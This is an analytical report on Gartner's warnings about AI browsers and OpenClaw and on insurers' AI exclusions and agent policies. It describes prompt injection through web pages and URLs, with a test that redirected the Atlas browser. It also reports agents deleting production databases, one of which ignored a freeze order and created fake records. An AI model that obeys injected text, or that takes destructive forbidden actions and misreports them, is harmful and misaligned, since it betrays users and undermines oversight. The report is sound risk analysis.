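In Pain and Romanosky's report, Dingchen Ning describes a study of an American broker's data from 2019 to 2022, which found that companies at higher risk were more likely to buy insurance. Insured companies could therefore have more breaches than uninsured ones even if insurance made each of them safer, so comparing the two groups at a single point in time would not show whether insurance reduces risk. The study found no sign that buying insurance increased a company's risk, which is mild evidence against serious moral hazard. But it did not show that insurance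 reduced risk, so the net regulatory effect of insurance remains unclear.

A better study would compare companies that renew their policies in different months. If an insurer started requiring MFA for remote access in January, customers renewing that month would have to comply at once, while those renewing in July would have six more months. News of attacks, new laws and Microsoft's defaults would affect both groups at the same time. If MFA use rose from 50% to 75% by January in the first group but only to 55% in the second, the requirement would probably explain the extra 20 points.

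This would show how much sooner companies adopted MFA, but not whether they would never have adopted it otherwise. To find that out, researchers would also need to follow similar uninsured companies and those the insurer turned away for several years. Login records from a provider such as Microsoft would be better evidence than questionnaires, because they show which accounts actually use MFA.

Measuring the effect on losses would be harder. An insurer could give free hardware login keys to a randomly chosen half of its customers and compare the two halves' claims. If about 9.6% of customers normally had an event each year, it would need roughly 1,300 companies in each half for a good chance of detecting a 31% reduction, the difference Marsh McLennan found for full use of MFA. To detect a 9% reduction, it would need about 17,500 in each half. Few insurers have that many customers willing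 to take part, so several would have to pool their data.

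## Warnings about AI agents and measured use in companies

Gartner's December 2025 warning about AI browsers should be easier to study than its warnings about the iPhone and the cloud, because several security companies were already recording which AI tools employees ran on their work computers. But none seems to have published a count of AI browsers in the same companies before and after the warning. The available figures cover other agents, other periods or the general public, and most come from companies that sell protection against the risks they measure.

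### What Gartner told security chiefs

The Gartner analysts Dennis Xu, Evgeny Mirolyubov and John Watts published "Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now" on 1 December 2025. The best-known AI browsers then were Comet, from the AI search company Perplexity, and ChatGPT Atlas, which OpenAI had released in October. The analysts called AI browsers "too risky for general adoption by most organizations", according to APH Networks' *Security Experts Warn Companies to 'Block All AI Browsers Now'*, which reprints part of a PCMag article.

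Their main concern was prompt injection, an attack in which text on a web page gives the browser's agent instructions that the user never wrote. They also worried that an AI browser could send the contents of open tabs to an AI company's servers, where the employer would lose control of them. An agent might be tricked into entering an employee's password on a fake site, or might make an expensive mistake without any attacker, such as booking the wrong flight. Infosecurity Magazine adds the worry that employees would tell the browser to complete their compulsory security training for them.

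A company that had assessed the AI service behind a browser and allowed it still had to teach staff to keep highly sensitive data out of open tabs. Techzine reports that Gartner thought some technical limits, such as blocking email functions, would reduce the risk but not make the browsers safe. Gartner expected companies to permit only a few uses even after a careful risk analysis.

Some security specialists doubted that companies could carry out the assessment. In TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers*, Will Tran of the security company Spin.AI pointed out that AI vendors do not let customers audit their models. A customer can check how long a vendor keeps its data, but that doesn't show how easily a web page could mislead the agent. The exception was therefore probably of little use to many companies. "For now" could also mean a long time, since Thurrott reported that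 Gartner expected understanding the risks to take "years, not months".

### How a web page can mislead an agent

When a user asks an AI browser to summarise a page, the browser sends the request and the page's text together to a language model. The model has no fully reliable way to distinguish the user's instructions from the page's text, so it may follow a sentence on the page that is addressed to the AI.

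The security company Cyberhaven describes a simple test in *Browser Agent Security Risk* (2025). Its researchers built a web page with an instruction for ChatGPT to go to Facebook. When they opened the page in the Atlas browser and asked what was on it, the assistant described Facebook instead.

That result was harmless, but an agent can often act in accounts where the user is already logged in. Ordinary browsers try to keep websites separate, so that a page in one tab can't read the email in another. An agent that can read and act across tabs weakens this protection, and an attacker who controls the agent may not need the user's password.

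Avoiding suspicious websites helps only partly. Infosecurity Magazine describes a flaw that the security company Cato Networks found in November 2025, in which an attacker adds hidden instructions to the web address of a legitimate site. OpenAI's security chief, quoted by Cyberhaven, called prompt injection a "frontier, unsolved security problem".

Britain's NCSC also warned about prompt injection in December 2025. It thought developers might never be able to prevent these attacks completely and should therefore limit the damage a successful attack could do. This was closer to advice on safe design than to Gartner's call for a block, but a security chief could cite both as reasons to wait.

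### The case against a ban

Critics mostly accepted Gartner's account of the risks but thought a ban would fail. Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* argues that employees were already pasting confidential documents into chatbots, and that Microsoft, Slack and Zoom had built agents into software that companies could not realistically ban. Randolph Barr, security chief of Cequence Security, told TechNewsWorld that people would try AI browsers at home and then start using them at work.

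Many of these critics had something to sell. The Security Boulevard article recommends buying tools to monitor agents and names several vendors. It also overstates how similar the risks of chatbots and browser agents are. Someone who pastes a contract into a chatbot leaks that contract, whereas a misled agent in a logged-in browser might open other documents and send them somewhere. A company that blocked Comet and Atlas would still have other agents, but fewer that could both use staff accounts and read any page on the web.

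The critics' argument about habits is harder to dismiss, because employees adopted cloud services without approval despite Gartner's advice, and they can download an AI browser just as easily.

### AI browsers before and after the warning

The best available baseline is Cyberhaven's data from October 2025, about five weeks before the warning. Within a week of Atlas's release, at least one employee had downloaded it in 27.7% of the companies Cyberhaven monitored. But Atlas ran only on Macs at the time, and just 1.7% of company Macs had it. The first figure is much higher because a single download was enough for a company to be counted. New downloads fell quickly, from 7 per 1,000 Macs on the first day to 1.3 on the seventh.

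Cyberhaven also reports that 67% "of users" in the technology sector had downloaded Atlas. This almost certainly means 67% of companies, because Cyberhaven found no organisation where more than about 10% of the workforce had downloaded it. Most companies could therefore have blocked Atlas that autumn without interrupting many people's work.

Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption and Risk Report* (2026) covers December 2025 to June 2026, but it does not count AI browsers. It does show that other agents kept spreading:

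| Measure in companies monitored by Cyberhaven | Start | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees using online AI tools such as chatbots | 34.2% (December 2025) | 37.7% |
| Developers using AI coding assistants | 49.5% (December 2025) | 55.5% |
| Users of three desktop AI apps (January 2026 = 100) | 100 | 143 |

Use of coding assistants reached 60.5% in May, then fell. Cyberhaven writes that use of these assistants grew roughly six times faster than use of the online tools. That matches its figures for May but not for June, by which time use of coding assistants had risen 6 percentage points and use of online tools 3.5.

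The desktop apps can read files and take actions on an employee's computer, so they pose some of the same risks as AI browsers. Their combined user total also includes very different trends. Claude Desktop's user count grew about thirteenfold from a small base, while ChatGPT's desktop app lost a third of its users and Microsoft's lost about four fifths. Gartner's warning can hardly explain why employees preferred one desktop app to another. Some companies may have blocked AI browsers and approved desktop agents instead, in which case the warning had more effect on which agent employees used than on whether they used one.

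Website owners can also count agents among their visitors, although they usually can't tell whether a visitor is at work. *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)* (Packer, 2026) found that agents browsing for a person made up 0.2% of 9.8 million visitors over 30 days, or about 1 in 300 after excluding bots. Packer's company sells a service that detects agents, so it had no reason to report a low figure. *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Comet sent only 3.6% of the agent requests that the company HUMAN Security recorded in October 2026, while Meta's agent, Muse, sent 59%. About 85% of all the agent requests went to product and search pages, which suggests that many came from shoppers.

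These low figures may not be the result of Gartner's warning. If companies had few AI browsers in late 2026, the reason might be that people didn't find them useful. Thurrott wrote at the time of the warning that no AI browser was good at automating tasks, and expected many users to give up. Palo Alto Networks' *AI and the New Browser Security Landscape* likewise describes the promised productivity gains as unproven for lack of adoption, though the company sells a competing browser.

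### Blocking and unapproved use

BetaNews' *GenAI data policy violations more than doubled in 2025* reports that nine in ten organisations monitored by the security company Netskope blocked at least one generative AI application. But this figure comes from a review of 2025, so most of the data predate Gartner's warning. It would also include companies that blocked a single chatbot and allowed every AI browser.

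Netskope found that 47% of people who used generative AI at work did so at least partly through personal accounts. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) gives an almost identical figure for the share of AI conversations that took place under personal identities. Because the first figure counts people and the second counts conversations, they don't show that personal use stayed level. Akamai's data come from LayerX, a browser security company it had recently bought.

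LayerX also counted AI extensions, small programs that add an assistant to an ordinary browser. About 17.7% of users at companies with 1,000 to 2,500 employees had one, compared with 9.5% at larger companies. Nearly three quarters of the extensions requested permissions that LayerX rated high or critical. A company that blocks Comet but allows extensions may still face much of the risk Gartner described.

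Cyberhaven found a similar difference by company size in the use of online AI tools. At companies of up to 1,500 people, 42.3% of employees used them, compared with 31.5% at larger ones. Large companies are more likely to pay for Gartner's research, but they also have longer approval processes and more lawyers, so the gap is weak evidence of Gartner's influence.

Surveys suggest that employees often ignore bans on AI tools. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that 66% of office workers admitted secretly using banned AI tools, in a survey apparently from the software company PagerDuty. *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (Hale, 2026) reports that half of workers used unapproved tools every month, apparently from a survey by the office equipment company Ricoh. Neither figure is specific to AI browsers or agents.

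Some employees may not know they are breaking a rule. In *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), a survey by Okta, which sells login systems, 65% of executives thought their organisation's AI policies were very clear, but 57% of office staff found them unclear, hard to find or non-existent. An analyst can persuade a security chief to ban a tool without the people who use it hearing about the ban. Software that blocks the download would solve this on company computers, but not on an employee's own laptop.

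### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a free AI agent that became popular in January 2026. Users give it their login details for online services and send it instructions through apps such as WhatsApp. It can run commands on their computer, change files and send emails. Its developer, Peter Steinberger, released it as open-source software, so companies could not control its spread by refusing to buy it.

Gartner warned against OpenClaw within weeks. Security Boulevard's *The ‘Absolute Nightmare’ in Your DMs* (2026) quotes Gartner calling the design "insecure by default". Gartner advised companies to block OpenClaw downloads and network traffic, according to *Gartner Says Block OpenClaw*, a blog post from a business that sells OpenClaw services and disagreed with the advice.

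There was good reason for concern about OpenClaw. Conscia, an IT services company, reports that researchers had found more than 800 malicious add-ons in the agent's public library, about a fifth of the total. The security company Bitdefender also detected the agent on company computers. Token Security, another vendor, found unauthorised use at 22% of its business customers, according to The Biggish's *OpenClaw's security flaws expose enterprise risk*. The article's headline wrongly gives the figure as 22% of all OpenClaw installations. As with Atlas, a company could be counted even if only one employee used the agent.

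Adversa AI's *OpenClaw proved high-agency AI works* reports that the South Korean technology companies Naver, Kakao and Karrot banned OpenClaw, followed by Meta, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. China's government barred OpenClaw from banks, state-owned companies and government agencies. The company bans are the clearest examples of companies doing what Gartner recommended, but Gartner may have had little influence on them. Meta acted after an internal incident, and all seven companies employ security specialists who could judge the risk themselves.

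The Register's *Clouds rush to deliver OpenClaw-as-a-service offerings* reported that several cloud providers were already offering OpenClaw while Gartner was urging administrators to remove it. One of them, Tencent Cloud, let customers install it with a single click. Running OpenClaw on a rented server keeps it away from the files on an employee's laptop, but it may still have the employee's passwords.

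Public interest kept growing after the warning. *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding* (Franzen, 2026) reports that searches for OpenClaw peaked in March 2026 and had fallen substantially by the end of August. The fall may reflect a passing fashion, or competition from companies such as Anthropic, which had added similar features to its own products by March.

Franzen reports that OpenClaw 2.0 added role-based permissions, approval controls, audit records and stronger sandboxing, which limits what the agent can reach on a computer. These changes dealt with many of the complaints about the first version. But the developers were also trying to turn a personal tool into one that companies would use, and companies would have wanted these features even if Gartner had published nothing.

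Government advice had also become more accommodating. In its May 2026 *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw*, Singapore's cybersecurity agency, CSA, acknowledged "real productivity benefits" alongside serious risks and directed readers to a case study on using OpenClaw responsibly.

### Forecasts from the same advisers

Gartner advised security chiefs to block AI browsers while predicting that 90% of business-to-business buying would go through AI agents by 2028. Both can be right, because a company could ban browsers that employees download while building a purchasing agent that can use only approved suppliers and must ask before spending more than a set amount.

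Gartner thought it would take years just to understand the risks of AI browsers, including the risk that an agent would buy the wrong thing. Yet it also forecast that within two or three years, agents would take part in nearly all of companies' purchasing. A company that believed both predictions would have to trust other kinds of agents with its money before anyone fully understood the risks of browser agents.

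Managers probably also take different messages from Gartner. The security chief notices the warning, while the head of sales notices that customers will soon buy through agents and that the company must prepare. As with cloud computing in 2008, both can cite Gartner in support. The sales argument may be more persuasive, because a forecast that nearly everyone will use agents makes a block on them look temporary, even to the security chief.

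Gartner continued to publish both reasons to adopt AI and warnings about it. In November 2026 Gartner (2026) announced that AI-driven competitive displacement, the danger of losing business to rivals that use AI better, had entered the top five emerging risks in its quarterly survey. The same month, TMTPost's *Gartner 2027十大技术趋势* reported a Gartner forecast that by 2028 companies would trace 25% of security breaches to the abuse of AI agents. That forecast also assumes that agents will be common. Gartner does not seem to have publicly withdrawn its advice on AI browsers.

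Forrester has also sent mixed messages. In the autumn of 2025 it predicted that a company's use of AI agents would cause a publicly disclosed breach in 2026. But its *Don’t Call It A Browser War*, written the day after Atlas's release, discussed how the browser could bring shopping by AI agents closer. In March 2026, while Gartner's warning about OpenClaw was still circulating, the Forrester analyst Charlie Dai said in the CNBC article *OpenClaw’s ChatGPT moment sparks concern that AI models are becoming commodities* (2026) that attention was moving towards agent frameworks that offered "autonomy, usability, locality, and control". Dai was describing the market, not advising companies to install OpenClaw, but a manager who wanted the agent could easily cite the remark as a recommendation.

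Vendors can profit from Gartner's warning as well as its forecasts. Palo Alto Networks' *Prisma Browser* (2026) cites Gartner's advice to block AI browsers while promoting the company's own browser with AI agents. Gartner had already been recommending secure enterprise browsers, whose settings a company controls centrally. Google's *Complimentary 2026 Gartner® Market Guide for Secure Enterprise Browsers* advertises a Gartner estimate that their adoption will rise from 10% to 25% by 2028. The advice to block AI browsers may therefore lead some buyers to choose a different AI browser with better controls.

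### Delay, avoidance and safer settings

Some evidence suggests that worries about safety delay companies' use of AI. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had intentionally slowed their use of AI because of possible errors and malfunctions. The figure does not show how long they waited or whether an analyst had influenced them. Adoption can also be fast despite such delays, since Trout and colleagues report that companies' spending on the most advanced AI grew by more than 300% in 2025.

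Evidence that companies avoided agents for long is harder to find. Companies banned OpenClaw and blocked particular applications, but there are no good figures on how many bans remain in place. Use of some products also grew rapidly while companies banned others. Netskope, which monitors customers' network traffic, found that traffic using the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to company data and tools, quadrupled in ten weeks. It published that figure in *Beyond Shadow AI* (2026) in July, more than seven months after Gartner's warning about browsers. Some of the traffic may come from a few heavy users, so the increase doesn't mean that four times as many companies were using agents.

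Safer settings are more common, but vendors often set them. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise*, Atlas was off by default on the Enterprise plan, and OpenAI advised companies to test it only with low-risk data. On the Business plan, it was available by default. OpenAI already required an administrator's approval for Enterprise access at launch, so Gartner's later warning did not cause that safeguard, though it may have given administrators a reason to leave Atlas off.

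*10 Browser Security Vendors Making Moves In 2026* (Alspach, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Microsoft, Google and several security companies had announced new browser protections. It attributes the announcements to companies' growing use of AI tools and agents and the risks that came with it. Gartner may have increased demand for such protections, but successful demonstrations of prompt injection would have too.

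Companies have been slower to change their own controls. In Okta's survey, only 34% of organisations applied the same security controls to agents as to human staff. This is a rough measure, because a sensible company might set stricter limits for agents than for staff. Trout and colleagues cite another survey in which only one in five companies had a mature system for governing agents. Neither survey shows whether companies that followed analysts' warnings did better.

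### How to measure the effect of the warning

Netskope may already have some of the necessary data. IT Brief UK reports that Netskope's 2026 study used records from a group of its customers between June 2025 and July 2026, starting nearly six months before Gartner's warning. Cyberhaven's *AI Risk Report 2026* (2026) covered 222 companies. Either vendor could publish the weekly share of work computers on which someone used an AI browser, counting only companies that it monitored throughout the period.

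Simply comparing November with January would still be misleading. Atlas was new, so downloads were already falling after the first rush, and an updated version or a new rival could have raised them again. As with the earlier warnings, it would be better to compare Gartner's clients with similar non-subscribers, though this would measure only what Gartner's research added to the news coverage. Researchers could also compare clients that opened the report with those that didn't.

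Suppose half of Cyberhaven's 222 companies were clients. If 30% of the clients blocked AI browsers within three months, compared with 15% of the others, a sample of that size would have roughly a three in four chance of detecting the difference. It would probably miss a smaller effect, such as 20% against 15%.

The researchers would also need the dates when each company blocked AI browsers and lifted any block, to distinguish companies that delayed using them from those that avoided them. Records of settings would show whether companies that allowed the browsers kept agents out of email or required approval for purchases. These records should cover Edge and Chrome as well as specialised AI browsers. Counts of extensions and desktop agents would show whether employees had switched to those instead, but monitoring work computers would miss what employees did on their own devices.

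## Insurance for AI agents: exclusions, new policies and required safeguards

While Gartner was advising companies to block AI browsers and OpenClaw, insurers were deciding whether to pay for harm caused by AI agents. During 2026, many American insurers prepared to refuse coverage, while a few specialist insurers and start-ups sold policies that explicitly covered AI. There is little evidence so far that either development has changed how companies use agents.

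### The three standard exclusions

Many American insurers take their policy wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk that is unrelated to the standards body that publishes ISO 27001. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office introduced three optional AI exclusions for commercial general liability insurance, which pays when a company injures someone, damages their property or causes certain other harms, such as libel. The table follows Verisk's descriptions in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

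| Form | Cover it removes if the harm arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" such as libel |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage caused by the company's products or finished work |

The forms do not mention AI agents, but they almost certainly apply to them. According to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, an article from the insurance agents' trade association Big “I”, Verisk's definition includes any system trained on data that can create content or responses, including text and code. An agent built on a language model creates such content whenever it plans a task or writes a command. Trout and colleagues think the definition works for an exclusion but is too coarse for selling cover, because an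 agent that moves money is riskier than a program that only drafts text.

The words "arising out of" make the exclusions broad. In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026), Matt Levin of Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace for contractors, warned that a builder who used AI for a single estimate could lose cover if that estimate contributed to a later claim. *What construction companies should know*, by the large broker Gallagher, gives the example of a faulty AI-assisted drawing that leads to a structural failure. The insurer might refuse to pay even if the builder's staff had checked and approved the drawing.

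Many everyday agent losses fall outside these forms because general liability insurance never covered them. If an agent deletes its own company's files, no outsider is harmed, so the company would claim on its cyber policy instead. If an agent gives a client bad advice, the company would claim on its professional liability policy. Some insurers are restricting those policies too. The insurer W.R. Berkley has written an "absolute" AI exclusion for professional liability policies and for those that protect directors. According to Insurance Journal, it applies even when a company fails to notice that someone else's content came from AI. The law firm Fenwick adds that insurers can also narrow cover less visibly, by revising definitions or adding questions to the application form.

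### From filings to policies

American insurers generally file a new form with state regulators before using it. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed the ISO exclusions or their own versions by April 2026, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). By the end of July, Trades Coverage had counted 4,078 filing records for such exclusions, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were in force.

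That count is of filing records, so the headline about thousands of policies is wrong. An insurer that files one form in 40 states would presumably create 40 records, and it could then attach the form to all of its policies or to none. Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* calls a filed form a "back-pocket tool" that an insurer may keep for its riskiest customers. It also reports data from Insuraviews, which tracks filings, showing that seven insurers made over 60% of the AI exclusion filings between January and late April.

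Insuraviews found that regulators had approved over 41% of the filings and rejected fewer than 1%, so more than half were probably still pending. Trout and colleagues give an approval rate of over 80%, perhaps because their source treated pending filings differently.

Nobody seems to have published how many policies contain an AI exclusion. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms at Verisk, told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Most insurers' policies still did not address AI in September, according to *Most carriers are silent on AI* (Rosanes, 2026). *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies by November.

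Competition may slow insurers' adoption of broad AI exclusions. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer, told Insurance Journal that a broad exclusion could make a policy harder to sell now that nearly every business uses AI. Brokers don't like broad exclusions either. John Doyle of Marsh, whose clients would be among those losing cover, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

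### How much cover is still silent

Trout and colleagues reported in July 2026 that, as of March, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent coverage, meaning it came from policies that neither explicitly included nor excluded agents. The figure comes from Aon, a broker that employs three of the paper's co-authors and could earn commission on dedicated AI policies. It is probably a rough judgement, because insurers that have never asked customers about agents can't know how much agent risk they carry. But few policies mentioned agents, so it is believable that a large majority of the exposure was silent.

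Silent coverage leaves companies unsure which policy would pay, or whether any would. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production databases of PocketOS, a software company. Salangsang (2026) uses the case in *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* to show how hard it can be to tell. In September the insurer AXA XL and the security consultancy S-RM described four kinds of AI loss: payment fraud using a faked voice or video, a data breach, a faulty output that harms a third party, and an outage at an important AI provider. Hinton (2026), in *One AI Failure, Four Policies*, notes that even AXA XL did not state which policy would cover each one.

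Existing policies may pay for some of these losses. Jones Day (2026), a law firm, suggests that cyber or property insurance could cover the business a company loses when an AI logistics system fails. The courts have given little guidance so far. In July, McMullin knew of no leading case on the new exclusions, and in December *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) still referred to "coming coverage fights".

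### Careful companies or uninsured ones

An exclusion could make a company more careful by removing moral hazard, but only if the company knows about it. Erin Kenneally believes that many companies have lost cover without noticing, according to *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026). Her start-up sells underwriters evidence for pricing AI risk, so she gains from such worries, but the claim is plausible because small companies rarely read every page of a renewal. A company that doesn't know about its exclusion will be as careless as an insured one, but will have to bear any loss itself.

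A blanket exclusion also gives a company no guidance on which safeguards to add. Gallagher's builder can prevent some accidents by having staff check the AI's drawings, but doing so doesn't get it any cover. A small builder that could never pay for a collapsed building has less reason to prevent accidents, and the victims of a collapse may get nothing.

Exclusions would do more for safety if they made exceptions for companies that adopt specific safeguards. Big "I" reports that Insuraviews expects some insurers to restore cover for companies that disclose their use of AI and keep auditable records. Insurers created a similar incentive when they made multi-factor authentication (MFA) a condition of cover.

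No company appears to have said publicly that it changed, delayed or withdrew an AI agent because of an exclusion. In a 2026 survey of contractors, the group whose policies Trades Coverage studied, 38% said AI had a measurable effect on their business, up from 17% in 2025. The survey was by ServiceTitan, which sells software to contractors. This rise is only weak evidence that exclusions haven't slowed adoption, since many of those surveyed may not have had an exclusion in their policies yet, and AI use might have grown faster without exclusions.

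In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper for the American think tank CSIS, Allen (2026) expects insurers' withdrawal to slow companies' adoption of AI. This could happen through customers' contracts. Gallagher notes that public agencies often assume a contractor's standard liability policy covers injuries and property damage. If agencies start checking for AI exclusions, a contractor might have to choose between using the AI tool and taking the job. Buying back the excluded cover could be difficult. Trades Coverage found no separate product for contractors from insurers that file their forms with the states.

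### Policies that cover AI by name

Affirmative coverage for AI comes either as an addition to an existing policy, often a cyber policy, or as a separate policy. Trout and colleagues report that separate policies have limits of up to $50 million and cover failures such as invented answers, leaked data and copyright infringement. They think the largest users of AI will need ten to a hundred times as much coverage.

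Sellers differ in what they insure and how closely they examine the customer's AI. Munich Re, a large German insurer, has for several years assessed AI products and then insured the developers' promises about how well they perform. Armilla, a Canadian start-up, also evaluates an AI system before arranging cover for it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works, combines insurance with audits against a standard it wrote.

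Testudo, another start-up, focuses on lawsuits. Gallagher used its records to report a 137% rise in American AI lawsuits between 2024 and 2025, according to Carrier Management. Patent and copyright claims made up 23% of the cases. Restricting what an agent can do in a company's systems would have prevented few of those claims, so an insurer that learned mainly from lawsuits might not ask about such restrictions.

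Some newer sellers offer or plan insurance specifically for AI agents. In November 2026, the cyber insurer Cowbell launched a separate policy for small and medium-sized companies that covers harm caused by their agents that ordinary cyber and liability policies leave out (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*). Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, raised $10 million to monitor all of a company's agents, block harmful actions before they happen and insure the remaining risk, according to *AI exclusions are spreading* (Insurance Business, 2026). Harbor would lose money each time its software missed a harmful action, which gives it a strong reason to make the software work. But it would also have a reason to block too much, which might lead customers to switch the software off.

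Companies say they want such insurance. Trout and colleagues cite a survey by the Geneva Association, the insurance think tank, in which over 90% of business leaders saw a need for cover tailored to generative AI and more than two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. Demand came mainly from technology suppliers, companies with private equity or venture capital backing, and fields such as finance, law and medicine. The survey didn't commit anyone to buying, however, and Kenneally said in November 2026 that most companies had not bought an AI policy. American insurers have to report cyber insurance sales separately but not AI sales, so there are no good figures on how many AI policies they have sold.

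### Standards for agents

An insurer that can't inspect every agent may rely on a certificate instead. Trout and colleagues compare four standards that it could use.

| Standard | Publisher and year | How often it changes | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001 | International Organization for Standardization, 2023 | Probably every five years | Required, with no minimum score |
| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST, 2023 | Every few years | Recommended; there is no certificate |
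| STAR for AI | Cloud Security Alliance, 2025 | Unknown | Required, with no minimum score |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC, 2025 | Every quarter | Agents must reach minimum scores in quarterly tests |

The difference is clearest for a known fault, such as an agent inventing answers. AIUC-1 requires specific safeguards, such as filters that check answers against source documents, and an outside tester must confirm they work. NIST names the problem and suggests remedies. STAR for AI has a general requirement to check outputs. ISO 42001 requires a company to define and document its own checks but does not mention invented answers.

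This comparison favours AIUC-1, and three of the paper's authors, including the lead author, work for AIUC. They disclose the conflict and also list the standard's drawbacks, such as the burden of keeping up with changing requirements. With quarterly updates, AIUC-1 would change more times in three years than PCI DSS has in 21, although many of the changes may be small.

A certificate for a company's management does not show that a particular agent is safe. Anthropic and Microsoft both hold ISO 42001 certificates for some of their services, but a customer can still give an agent built on those services too much access. NIST's framework may matter more after an accident. Trout and colleagues expect American courts to use it to judge whether a company took reasonable care, as they do with NIST's cybersecurity framework. In early 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also asked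 the public how to secure agents and started an initiative on standards for them.

There are no good figures on how many companies have adopted AI standards. NIST's framework has no certificate to count, and Trout and colleagues don't report how many companies hold an AIUC-1, STAR for AI or ISO 42001 certificate. They recommend that insurers reward companies for adopting a robust standard, but give no evidence that most insurers already do.

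### What underwriters ask about agents

Insurers learn little about whether an agent is safe from their usual questions about MFA and endpoint software. An agent often works in accounts where the user has already logged in, so MFA won't stop it from deleting a database. Hinton reports Kenneally's estimate that standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. The estimate depends heavily on which incidents Kenneally included. No cyber control would prevent a chatbot from libelling someone, but backups would help a company whose agent had deleted its files.

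Trout and colleagues suggest that underwriters ask whether an agent only recommends actions or carries them out, which systems it can reach, what records it leaves, and how often staff overrule it. They also mention the "rule of two", under which an agent may do at most two of three things: read material from untrusted sources, see private data, and send information out or make important changes. An AI browser that reads any web page, sees the user's email and can send messages does all three. Removing any one of these abilities makes it much harder for a malicious web page to steal the email.

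Insurers would have to ask about safeguards precisely on their application forms. In 2025 a user told a coding agent from the software company Replit to freeze all changes. The agent deleted a production database anyway and created about 4,000 fake records. If an insurer had asked whether the agent had been told not to alter live data, the truthful answer would have been yes. A better question is whether the agent was able to delete the database without a person's approval.

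It is unclear how many cyber insurers ask such questions. Trout and colleagues call for a standard application form, which suggests that insurers had not agreed on one by July 2026. They also cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's thought their customers managed AI risks adequately, so many underwriters may see no need to ask. No requirement for agents yet appears to be as widespread as the one for MFA.

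### Whether insurers can price an agent's safety

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that insurers will do little to make AI safer, because companies rarely have to report AI incidents and sometimes nobody can tell AI was involved. For example, the victim of a cyberattack may never learn that the attacker used AI to write the malicious software. Experts also disagree about which safeguards work, and brokers and customers will press insurers to keep their checks short. Schwarcz and Wolff therefore expect premiums based on revenue and industry, along with "symbolic safeguards" that help a company in court more than they prevent harm. They are more hopeful about risks such as self-driving car crashes, which are frequent and hard to hide.

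Trout replies that every new risk starts without claims data. An AI insurer can cheaply attack a working system to find its faults, whereas nuclear insurers could not cause a meltdown to study one. Insurers already know what a copyright lawsuit costs. Trout expects premiums that rise with AI use to restrain that use, even without such tests.

Trout and colleagues propose a formula that would use such tests:

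premium = severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × shared risk ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the average cost of an incident, probability is the chance of an incident per unit of use, and exposure is the amount of use. The next three factors adjust for the agent's design, the customer's industry and the risk that many customers will suffer losses at once.

Suppose a company's agents carry out 500,000 tasks a year, one task in 100,000 goes badly wrong, and each failure costs $40,000. The expected loss is $200,000 a year. With the three adjustments set to 1 and a profit margin of 10%, the annual premium is about $222,000. A safeguard that halved the failures would save the company about $111,000 a year in premiums, but only if the insurer had tested the agent. If the insurer based premiums on revenue, the safeguard would not reduce them.

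Basing premiums on revenue also weakens Trout's argument about the scale of use. If the company ran ten times as many tasks after buying the policy, its expected loss would rise to $2 million, but its premium would stay the same until renewal. A premium restrains use only if the insurer measures use and adjusts the price during the year. Trout and colleagues recommend getting usage data from the AI providers, but as a later step for the market.

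Rapid progress makes a yearly policy even less suitable. METR, which tests AI models, found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that the length of software task an agent can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold during a one-year policy. Losses need not grow tenfold, because a more capable agent may also make fewer mistakes. But companies tend to give such agents longer jobs and more access, so a company's use of agents may be very different from what it told the underwriter a year earlier.

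Testing every three months would help, since task length would grow only about 1.8-fold between tests. This is the best argument for a standard like AIUC-1, and for Trout's view that AI insurers must keep testing after they sell the policy. But insurers may not do so, because competition could still favour those that ask for fewer tests.

Trout and colleagues also estimate that AI incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% from 2023 to 2025, because incidents roughly doubled each year while use grew by about 350% a year. They warn that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions. Even if the estimate is right, total incidents still roughly quadrupled, which is bad for an insurer whose premiums don't rise with use.

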